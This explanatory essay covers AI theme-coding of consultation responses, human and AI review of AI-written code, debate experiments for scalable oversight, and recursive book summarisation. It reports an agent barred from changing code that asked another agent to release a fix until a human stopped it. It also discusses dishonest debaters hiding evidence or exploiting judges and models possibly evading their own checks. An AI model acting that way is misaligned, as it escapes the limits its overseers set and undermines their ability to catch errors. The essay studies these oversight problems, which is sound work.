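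The test favours Consult because every reviewer saw its themes first and then changed them where necessary. A reviewer disagrees with Consult only where that reviewer made a change, but two reviewers can disagree wherever either of them made one. If each reviewer independently leaves 73% of answers alone, both will leave only 53% alone (0.73 × 0.73). Reviewers can therefore easily agree with each other less often than with Consult, even if Consult is no better than they are. They may also accept suggested themes that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. A fairer test would have some reviewers start without suggestions.

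Consult did not perform better in every case. The DWP test also covered responses sent through a campaign website. In the first round, two reviewers had an F1 score of about 0.48 with each other, and about 0.46 and 0.42 with Consult. A later round with one reviewer per answer gave a score of 0.86.

Officials care most about which themes are most common, and the reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes very little. In the DWP test, themes moved half a place on average. The Incubator for AI also compared groups of respondents, which can reveal a pattern that no single answer shows. Consult performed about equally well for respondents with and without a disability, with F1 scores of 0.819 and 0.815.

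#### What a minister may miss

Consult was bad at recognising when an answer contained something new. In the Scottish test, it used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added that label, they also removed "No Reason Given" because they found a reason that Consult had missed. The reviewers later decided that Consult's first, longer list had covered many of these points before they shortened it, and that some of the labels were mistakes. Consult couldn't use either label in the DWP test.

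A count of themes also treats very different letters alike. Suppose one person writes that lip fillers are dangerous, and a nurse describes three patients with the same injury from the same product. Both letters might add one to the total for "safety concerns", although the nurse's letter contains evidence that the government could investigate. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so it is not an opinion poll, and one well-informed letter can matter more than a hundred that repeat a common view.

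Rare themes are also easy to overlook. When the Incubator for AI compared the order of themes in the DWP test, it left out any that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers to a question. If a question had 5,000 answers, a theme that appeared in 249 of them would be left out. The old method had a similar weakness because it also ended in a count, but an official who had read the nurse's letter could at least mention it to the minister.

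The Scottish officials said they would prefer not to check every response in future, but were uneasy about having no human checks. Members of the public gave their views on Consult for Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report*, and one liked "the human touch, the constant checking of it". Checking fewer responses would therefore save time but could reduce the public's trust.

Checking a random sample is a reasonable compromise for measuring how well Consult assigns themes. After the DWP consultation closed, reviewers checked 200 answers to each question and found an F1 score of 0.849. But a sample that size will probably miss a point that only one person made. If 5,000 people answer a question, the nurse's letter has a 4% chance of being in the sample.

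## Code review when AI writes and reviews the code

Software teams have the same problem as the officials with 70,000 consultation answers, because AI can now write more code than anyone has time to read. The raw evidence is the code itself, which everyone on the team can open. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company, which makes the Claude models, merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates how much more its engineers achieve, but the extra lines still add to what reviewers have to read.

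A developer who wants to change shared code usually opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review before it is merged into the codebase. It includes a *diff*, which shows the lines the change would remove and add. Traditionally a colleague reads the diff, looks for bugs, checks that tests cover the risky parts and asks about anything unclear. They then approve the change or ask for corrections. Reviewing also teaches a second person how the code works, which helps if it breaks while its author is away.

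Code reviews were often hasty even before AI. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, cite earlier research in which a typical review involved few people, a short discussion and a quick approval. It is therefore fairer to compare reviews of AI-written code with how people actually review each other's code than with a careful line-by-line reading.

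### How often people review AI-written code

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The pull requests all came from projects that at least 100 users had starred, and 61.4% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 58.8% had comments only from AI and 10.1% only from humans.

| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
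|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share with any review | 38.6% | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Of those reviewed, only by AI | 58.8% | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Of those reviewed, only by humans | 10.1% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Of those reviewed, by both | 31.1% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Share of all pull requests with a human comment | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The second and third columns cover only projects for which the researchers had both AI-written and human-written pull requests. In those projects, AI-written changes were slightly more likely to get a review, and humans commented on almost the same share of each kind. The first column is not limited to those projects, and on its own it gives the impression that developers let AI-written code through without looking.

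We calculate from these figures that, in the projects without human-written pull requests to compare, 17,840 of the 23,980 AI-written ones (74%) had no review. Those projects account for most of the unreviewed pull requests behind the 61.4% figure, and the data doesn't show whether they review human-written code more carefully. Some may belong to one person who has no colleague to ask. The 61.4% therefore reflects where people use AI agents more than how they treat the code.

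Even the comparison within the same projects has limitations. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. They also had to count a pull request as unreviewed if someone read and approved it without commenting, so the true number of human checks is probably higher in every column.

The clearest difference is that reviews by humans alone were about three times as common for human-written code as for AI-written code. On AI-written code, humans more often commented alongside an AI reviewer. About 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. The researchers classed nearly all the other comments as human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". So even when the same share of pull requests in two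 groups has a human comment, people may have checked one group less than the other.

#### Changes since 2025

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed GitHub projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. People seem to have become more careful, although the paper cites another study in which individual reviewers commented less on AI code as time went on.

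For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent to make it. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they count as the author. In practice they are somewhere in between. They did not write the code, so they may notice that the agent misunderstood the request, but they are unlikely to notice a mistake in their own request.

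A project can also keep reviewing the same share of its pull requests while people pay less attention to each line, because a review can cover more code than before without taking longer. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects had grown in code while human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of agents.

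### Longer discussions about AI code

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of code, from 300 GitHub projects. Conversations started by human reviewers averaged 11.8% more comments when the code was written by AI than when it was written by a human. The average for human-written code was 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five conversations.

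A change can get more comments without getting closer scrutiny. In one of the conversations, a reviewer asked an AI agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, but when the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, it replied that it could not create one. The discussion ran to 16 turns, and at least some of that effort went into finding out what the agent could do. Questions about the reasons for a change also made up a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments on AI code (17%) than on human code (31%).

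By contrast, between 85% and 87% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended without a reply. Developers adopted 16.6% of the specific code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. A suggestion that wasn't adopted may still have been right, for instance if the developer solved the problem in a different way.

These rates also understate how useful AI reviewers were, because AI reviewers made many more suggestions than humans did. Developers adopted about 14,600 of the 88,011 AI suggestions and about 14,500 of the 25,673 human ones. AI reviewers therefore supplied about as many adopted changes as humans in these projects, which Zhong and colleagues chose partly because they used AI review a lot. But developers also left more than 73,000 AI suggestions unused, compared with about 11,000 from humans.

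### What reviewers want before they approve

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about how they review code written by humans and by AI. About 65% said they start with less trust in AI-written changes.

| Answer | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases personally | 28.5% | 55.2% |
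| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Wants a clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| Wants a summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Wants a person to state that they can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

More of the respondents said they run or inspect tests for AI-written code than for human-written code, but an AI agent often writes the tests as well. If it wrongly assumes that a customer can have only one address, both the code and the test may contain that assumption, and the test will pass. Running the test is still useful, but passing it is weaker evidence that the code is correct than passing a test written by someone who knows the customers.

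Respondents also missed having an author they could question. A reviewer can ask a human colleague why the code handles a case in a certain way, but someone who submits AI-written code may not know. About 29% of respondents said unclear ownership would make them pause a review of AI-written code, twice as many as for human-written code.

These accounts describe what people believe they do. In the shared projects that Duma and colleagues studied, most of the reviewed AI-written changes had comments only from AI, which is hard to reconcile with reviewers reasoning through every critical case. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small code changes labelled as human or AI work. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

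*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, is about who does the extra work. AI makes it easy to produce a change, but the reviewer, who may be an unpaid volunteer, has to establish that it is safe. The paper cites a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects, 118 of which had a policy on AI contributions. Most of those policies allowed AI assistance, and 74% required a human to be involved.

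#### Why volume and polish weaken reviews

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain how AI changes code review by collecting what developers write about it in public. They sampled 3,100 documents, of which 1,837 were Reddit discussions and the rest were web articles. AI models labelled the passages relevant to code review, and the researchers used those passages to build a map of causes and effects.

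In many of the accounts, reviewers with too many changes to read begin to skim. Polished code makes this worse. Careless human programmers often leave signs, such as confusing names or messy formatting, that prompt reviewers to slow down. AI-written code usually looks tidy whether or not it is correct, so reviewers lose those signs.

Reviewers who skim also learn less about the code, which makes their next review harder. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which programmers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. If that holds in everyday work, the people who check AI code may gradually get worse at it.

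The map of causes is a set of hypotheses, because Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the effects occur. People who write about AI online are also often enthusiasts, critics or companies with something to sell. The sources disagreed on whether fully automated review makes code better or worse, and the researchers left the question open.

### AI reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies now use AI to review code because there is so much of it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that checks every pull request at OpenAI. Its forerunner, CriticGPT, a 2024 model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code, handled simpler tasks and was not practical for daily use. The newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run the code. OpenAI found that an AI reviewer with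 these abilities caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than one given only the diff.

The designers had to choose between precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's comments that are right, and *recall* is the share of real bugs that it finds. A reviewer that comments on everything suspicious has high recall, but developers soon stop reading its comments. OpenAI therefore accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for higher precision. It wants the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of

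P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right, and C_saved is the cost of the bug that it would prevent. C_check is the cost of a person's time to verify the comment, which they spend either way. C_false alarm is the further damage if the comment is wrong, such as an unnecessary change to working code. A comment is worth making when the total is above zero, which happens when

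P(correct) > (C_check + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

As an invented example, suppose that checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. If the bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 23% chance of being right (15/65). If the bug would waste only 12 minutes, the chance must be at least 88%. If it would waste a 40-hour week, less than 1% is enough. A reviewer that follows this formula should therefore hold back comments about minor bugs unless they are likely to be right, but mention a possible disaster even when the comment is probably wrong.

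*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), a study of GitHub projects, offers some support for OpenAI's concern about noise. Projects merged 45.2% of pull requests with comments only from automated reviewers and 68.4% of those with comments only from humans. In 60% of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only automated comments, most comments did not mention a serious problem. But the researchers identified serious problems largely by keywords and did not measure noise in the comments on merged pull requests. People may also have ignored some of the abandoned changes because they never wanted them.

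#### What the AI reviewers catch

In March 2026, Anthropic began offering customers a version of the code review system it uses internally. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes how several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, try to rule out false alarms and rank the remaining findings by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before it introduced the system internally to 54% afterwards.

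With the increase, many more changes get detailed feedback. It does not show that people read more code, because the AI can write the comments by itself. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but a busy engineer can ignore a comment without marking it. OpenAI used a stricter measure and found that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments.

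Two cases show what a skimming human can miss. A routine-looking pull request at Anthropic changed one line in a live service. The AI reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have stopped the service from verifying its users' identities. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they would not have caught it alone. In the other case, a customer's change touched code near an older bug that was wiping stored encryption keys. A person who read only the diff would have had little reason to look there.

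Anthropic later tested its reviewer on past failures. *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. That is a substantial gain, because all of these bugs had got past the checks in place at the time. But the test does not show how many false alarms engineers would also have had to read, or whether they would have acted on the correct warnings.

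### Treating a clean review as proof

When an AI reviewer finds nothing, a developer may conclude that the code is safe and merge it unread. This is a form of *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong AI output that a check would have exposed. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk and ask people to treat the reviewer as a support tool.

OpenAI's formula helps to explain why a clean review is weak evidence. It has no term for a bug that the reviewer fails to mention, so staying silent always scores zero. A reviewer built this way may suspect a small bug and rightly say nothing because the comment is not worth ten minutes of a developer's time. The developer cannot tell whether a silent reviewer suspected a bug or suspected nothing.

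The benefit of AI review also depends on whether people keep reading the code. Suppose that human reviewers catch half of all bugs and the AI catches a third of the rest, so that together they catch two thirds. If people then stop reading the code because the AI has already reviewed it, the AI would have to catch half of all bugs to match what human reviewers caught without it. We can't tell from Anthropic's figure of a third whether the AI would do so, because that figure covers only bugs that had already got past other checks.

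In a 2025 article by Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes need bug fixes afterwards than before. This is encouraging, but the article gives no numbers, and the AI reviewer was still an addition to human review at the time.

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that its AI reviewer would not approve pull requests, because that was "still a human call". In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, writes that Anthropic now reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, while Claude reviews and merges some of the rest. The company logs the reasons for each automated approval, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Some codebases still require strict human approval.

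Clinton's main argument for this is that human review was never perfect either. The article cites the software company Intercom, which lets AI approve 19% of its pull requests. Intercom doubled how often it releases software, and downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Other changes at the company could explain part of this, but it is some evidence that a team can automate some code approvals without causing more breakdowns.

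The article also gives a reason for keeping people involved. After a model upgrade, an AI agent that was allowed to investigate incidents but not to change code asked another Claude agent, which could change code, to release a fix. A human reviewer stopped it.

### When the same model writes and reviews the code

A reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes from the author. Suppose an AI model writes a program assuming that all times are in London time, but one supplier sends them in New York time. If the same model reviews the program, it may make the same assumption and miss the error. Two human colleagues can also share a mistaken belief, but they have usually worked on different things and seen different things go wrong.

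If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of bugs (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If they miss the same bugs, 30% get past both and the second review adds nothing. Real pairs of reviewers fall between these two cases.

In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, only 928 of the 278,790 conversations began with an AI agent reviewing AI-written code. In 94% of those 928, the agent was reviewing its own work.

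OpenAI has looked for signs of the problem, because the same underlying model writes and reviews code in Codex. Its reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. People changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both and that oversight has not weakened much.

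These figures are poor evidence about shared blind spots, because a bug that the writer and the reviewer both overlook produces no comment to count. The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. The comments on Codex's code may have been less useful, or people may have been less willing to rework code they hadn't written.

In a second test, OpenAI took problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and measured how many the newer reviewer could find with different amounts of computing. With every amount, the reviewer found a smaller share of the problems in Codex's code than in human-written code, and the share fell faster for Codex's code as OpenAI reduced the computing. This could be because the reviewer shares Codex's blind spots, or because the problems in Codex's code are harder to find.

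The test probably understates the problem, because it used only bugs that an AI reviewer had once found. It could not include the bugs that would matter most, which are those that every version of the model overlooks. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether a model is missing, or even learning to evade, its own checks.

Anthropic gives several AI reviewers one narrow job each, and Clinton writes that they "do not share biases and blindspots". The article has no measurements to support this. Narrow jobs should help if a single reviewer would spread its effort too thinly. But if all the reviewers run on Claude, they will share any gaps in its knowledge.

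Clinton's team has a better test, which is to insert malicious changes and see whether a new AI reviewer catches them. This measures recall directly, because the team knows where the inserted faults are. It covers only the kinds of fault that people think to insert, so the team would also need human readers to check ordinary code that the AI has passed.

Such readers need to understand the code, and Bodkin and colleagues doubt we can assume they do. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI's help. If nobody can, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work until somebody understands it.

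No company has yet tried these audits, but few are needed if the problem is common. If the people responsible can't explain 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. If they can't explain 5% of it, 90 audits are needed for the same chance.

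## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot read the text

When an AI reviewer flags a bug in AI-written code, a developer who doesn't understand the code has to decide whether the reviewer is right. *Debate* is a method for making such decisions easier. Two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a *judge*, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which answer is right. The debaters know more than the judge, and each tries only to win.

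*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on tasks that people can't assess directly. In one example, an AI called Alice suggests a holiday in Alaska and another called Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The argument has narrowed to one point that is easy to check, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about Alaska and Bali. The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

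Counting primes shows how far this narrowing can go. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion, too many for the judge to count. She must also give the number in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points out which. They divide that half again, and after about 30 divisions a single number remains. The judge checks whether it is prime and finds out who was lying. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle a very wide range of problems. But the judge must be able to check the last step without relying on either debater.

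### Accuracy with four and six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network they trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels chosen at random from the pen stroke. With six pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time.

In each debate, two AIs saw the whole image. The honest debater named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They took turns revealing a pixel until the judge had seen four or six, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted those pixels better. An image counted as a success only if the honest debater beat all nine possible wrong digits.

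| Pixels the judge saw | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

In the last column, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. This made lying much easier, because the liar could switch to a different wrong digit that fit the pixels already revealed.

The judge saw the same number of pixels with and without debate, so the improvement came from better-chosen evidence. The improvement also depended on the pixels being real, because debate "only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie", as Irving and colleagues write. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake any. If they could have, a liar who claimed that the digit was an 8 could have invented pixels in the shape of an 8, and the judge could not have told them from real ones.

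The liar could mislead the judge even with real pixels, and was most successful at passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. An honest debater could have refuted the 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels from the pen stroke. The judge therefore had no way to learn what was missing from the image. A manager who reads an email summary has much the same problem.

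Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the debaters argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per debate. If the honest debater says a spot is the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but must then explain why there is no green above or below it. In informal games the honest debater usually won. The possibility of a check can therefore discourage lies before anyone reveals a pixel.

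The 2018 experiment did not test whether the judge needed two debaters. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes a later version in which a single AI adviser sometimes chose all the evidence. When the judge had practised only on random parts of images, it gave more wrong answers with a more capable adviser, while its accuracy with debate stayed steady. But debate was barely better than combining the judge's answers from many random selections. When the judge practised on evidence that the adviser had chosen, the single adviser worked about as well as debate. On handwritten digits, a judge trained this way reached 95.8% accuracy with an adviser and 92.3% in the best version of debate. Debate may therefore have an advantage partly because judges aren't used to selective evidence. People can't easily get the same practice, because it took thousands of examples with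 known answers.

### Stories that the judge could not read

Later experiments used short science-fiction stories instead of images. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. Background knowledge was little help because the stories were fiction. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. They chose that answer at random, so the adviser argued for the wrong one about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in a similar position to this judge whenever they decide whether to accept one AI model's answer.

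In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used skilled human debaters to stand in for future AI. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and included 12 members of New York University's debating team and six of the researchers. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about 4% of the time. Debate judges did better even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

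In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters and 21 human judges, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The debating model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and an AI chose the most persuasive. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

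| Debaters or adviser | Judges | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | AI | 76% | 54% | 48% |

GPT-4 was a poor debater in 2023. It quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself, so the second row is mainly of historical interest.

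Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a larger test with only AI judges. It covered nine sets of questions, three of which had a text that the judge could not see. On those three, judges answered more questions correctly with debate than with a single adviser or no help, except that the weakest judge did no better with debate than with no help. But every judge did best when it could read the text, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that "information is best used directly, even by a weak model".

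Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges were much more accurate when they read the story (92.5%) than after a debate. For people the difference may be small. In earlier research, people who read the stories were right 89% of the time on a similar set of questions, barely more than the 88% after a debate. Debate is therefore most useful when the judge doesn't have the time or access to read the original.

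An adviser who is wrong half the time is also easier to beat than a real AI assistant. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it thought was right. On questions with a hidden text, it chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right just as often. Judges did better overall with this adviser than with a debate in which one side chose its answer the same way. But oversight is meant to catch errors, and judges were much worse at noticing when the adviser was wrong.

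On the other six sets of questions, such as maths and logic problems, the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate helped little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use that information. Finding the right evidence for a judge therefore helps only if the judge can assess it.

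### What a genuine quotation guarantees

In the experiments by Khan and Kenton, a simple program checked quotations. It searched the story for the exact words the debater had put in quotation marks and marked the quotation as verified if it found them. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations.

The mark means only that those words appear in the story, in that order and without a gap. The speaker may still be lying, the next sentence may reverse the meaning, or the words may not support the debater's claim. If a debater quoted "I can accept the 20th" from the engineer's email about the product launch but left out the condition about the safety test, the program would still mark the quotation as verified.

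The program also can't show that the story contains no evidence for the other side. In Khan's consultancies, judges chose the wrong answer 22% of the time. In 74% of those errors, they had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. These advisers quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have proved it wrong. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared they couldn't tell whether it didn't exist or the adviser was hiding it. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of the errors with human advisers.

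In a debate, the opponent can quote the rest of the engineer's sentence. This is probably the main reason debate worked better than consultancy in these experiments, but it depends on the opponent finding the right passage. The honest debater chose quotations poorly in 67% of the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, and in 26% the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. Judges also caused some errors by stopping too early. In a quarter of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

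When Khan and colleagues surveyed the judges during the trial rounds, 13 of the 16 who replied said that they mostly used quotations to decide. The researchers also tested AI judges, whose accuracy fell without the quotations and rose without the arguments. If people also judge better from quotations alone, a tool that showed a reader the best passages for and against a claim might help more than one that argued about it.

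Khan and colleagues write that without verified evidence, the debater on the wrong side could make up a different story. Kenton and colleagues doubt that a quote checker will be available for the hardest questions people will need AI to answer. For emails, contracts and web pages, however, the original already exists in searchable form.

### Newer debates without verified quotations

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on real facts that few people know, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The experiments involved 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Judges had only the debaters' claims and their own knowledge, because there was no hidden text to quote from and no program to check quotations.

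The share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topics, which helps explain the low starting points.

This is weaker evidence for debate than the rise of 16 percentage points suggests. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged a debate in this part of the study, so the margin of error on the 57.6% is about 10 points either way. That range includes the 50% that judges would have averaged by guessing. The debates may therefore have mostly made people doubt a false belief, which is useful, without leading them to the truth.

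Confident judges were also less reliable in Carro's experiment than in Khan's. When judges were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time in Khan's debates and 74% of the time in Carro's. The questions, debaters and judges all differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the lack of verified quotations. But the gap is what we would expect if judges had less to base their confidence on.

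*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also concerns public facts rather than a hidden story. In its experiments, people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change judged factual claims after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or a single adviser. Such claims are a harder test than an unfamiliar story, because judges begin with an opinion they may want to keep.

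Being able to look things up does not solve this problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. An opponent who has to present contrary evidence might counteract this, but the study did not test debate.

Combining several judges' votes is an easy way to improve accuracy, with or without quotations. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98% by pooling up to six people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones. With a similar method, the accuracy of Carro's groups rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the groups discuss their answers did not clearly improve accuracy further.

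AI judges got less consistent results. In Carro's experiments, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate had less room to help. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a paper on code and logic problems, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. It recommends testing whether a judge treats criticism as "an opportunity to verify rather than as testimony", though a judge who can't read the original text has little way to verify the criticism.

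### What happens as debaters grow stronger

Debate is attractive for overseeing advanced AI because a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent. Khan and colleagues found support for this using 20 versions of AI debaters. When both sides were more persuasive, AI judges were right more often, because the extra skill helped the honest side more. When judges heard from only one adviser, they were wrong more often if that adviser was more persuasive. Human judges also did worse with weaker debaters.

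Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern when skilled people replaced GPT-4. Judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies, although differences of this size could be chance. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters helped less than in Khan's experiment, and mostly on tasks with a text hidden from the judge. This makes sense if skill mainly helps the honest debater find better quotations.

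All of these debaters are now old, and none was much more capable than a person. The judge's ability also matters, as more capable AI judges were better at resisting a dishonest debater in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in the same study, debate did better than three other methods at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the AI under oversight grew stronger. That decline is the more worrying result for human oversight, because human judges won't improve as fast as AI debaters.

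A very capable liar might also avoid simple claims that an opponent can refute. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes earlier work in which dishonest debaters made arguments so long and complicated that the honest side couldn't rebut them briefly and clearly. The same paper found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, but Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

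### Books reduced to summaries of summaries

In the story debates, judges saw very little of the text, but the verified quotations were genuine. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, by OpenAI's Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), most of the people who rated the AI's book summaries saw plenty of text, but often none of it came from the book.

The model, a version of GPT-3, could read only about 1,500 words at a time, while the books averaged over 100,000, so a program cut each book into sections for the model to summarise. The program then joined about ten summaries at a time for the model to summarise, and the two repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. To train the model, people rated summaries at different levels, but they compared each one only with the text the model had just read. That text was part of the book at the lowest level and a set of earlier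 summaries at higher levels. Having people read whole books would have made each rating more than 50 times as expensive.

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is inviting her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". If that mistake reached the next level, a rater there would check the model's new summary against text that mentioned a proposal. A summary that correctly mentioned a dance would look wrong, and the rater could reward the model for repeating the mistake.

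Small error rates can add up in this way. Suppose a book needs three rounds of summarising, each round distorts 5% of the facts it passes on, and later rounds never correct them. About 14% of the facts in the final summary will be wrong (1 − 0.95³). A rater who compares the final summary with just the previous round's summaries can find only the errors from the last round, about a third of the total.

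Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and then rate the AI's final summaries. The ratings were lower than those for any single step, as we would expect if errors accumulate. Current models can read a whole book at once, so the scores are out of date. But errors can accumulate in the same way whenever one AI summarises reports written by other AIs.

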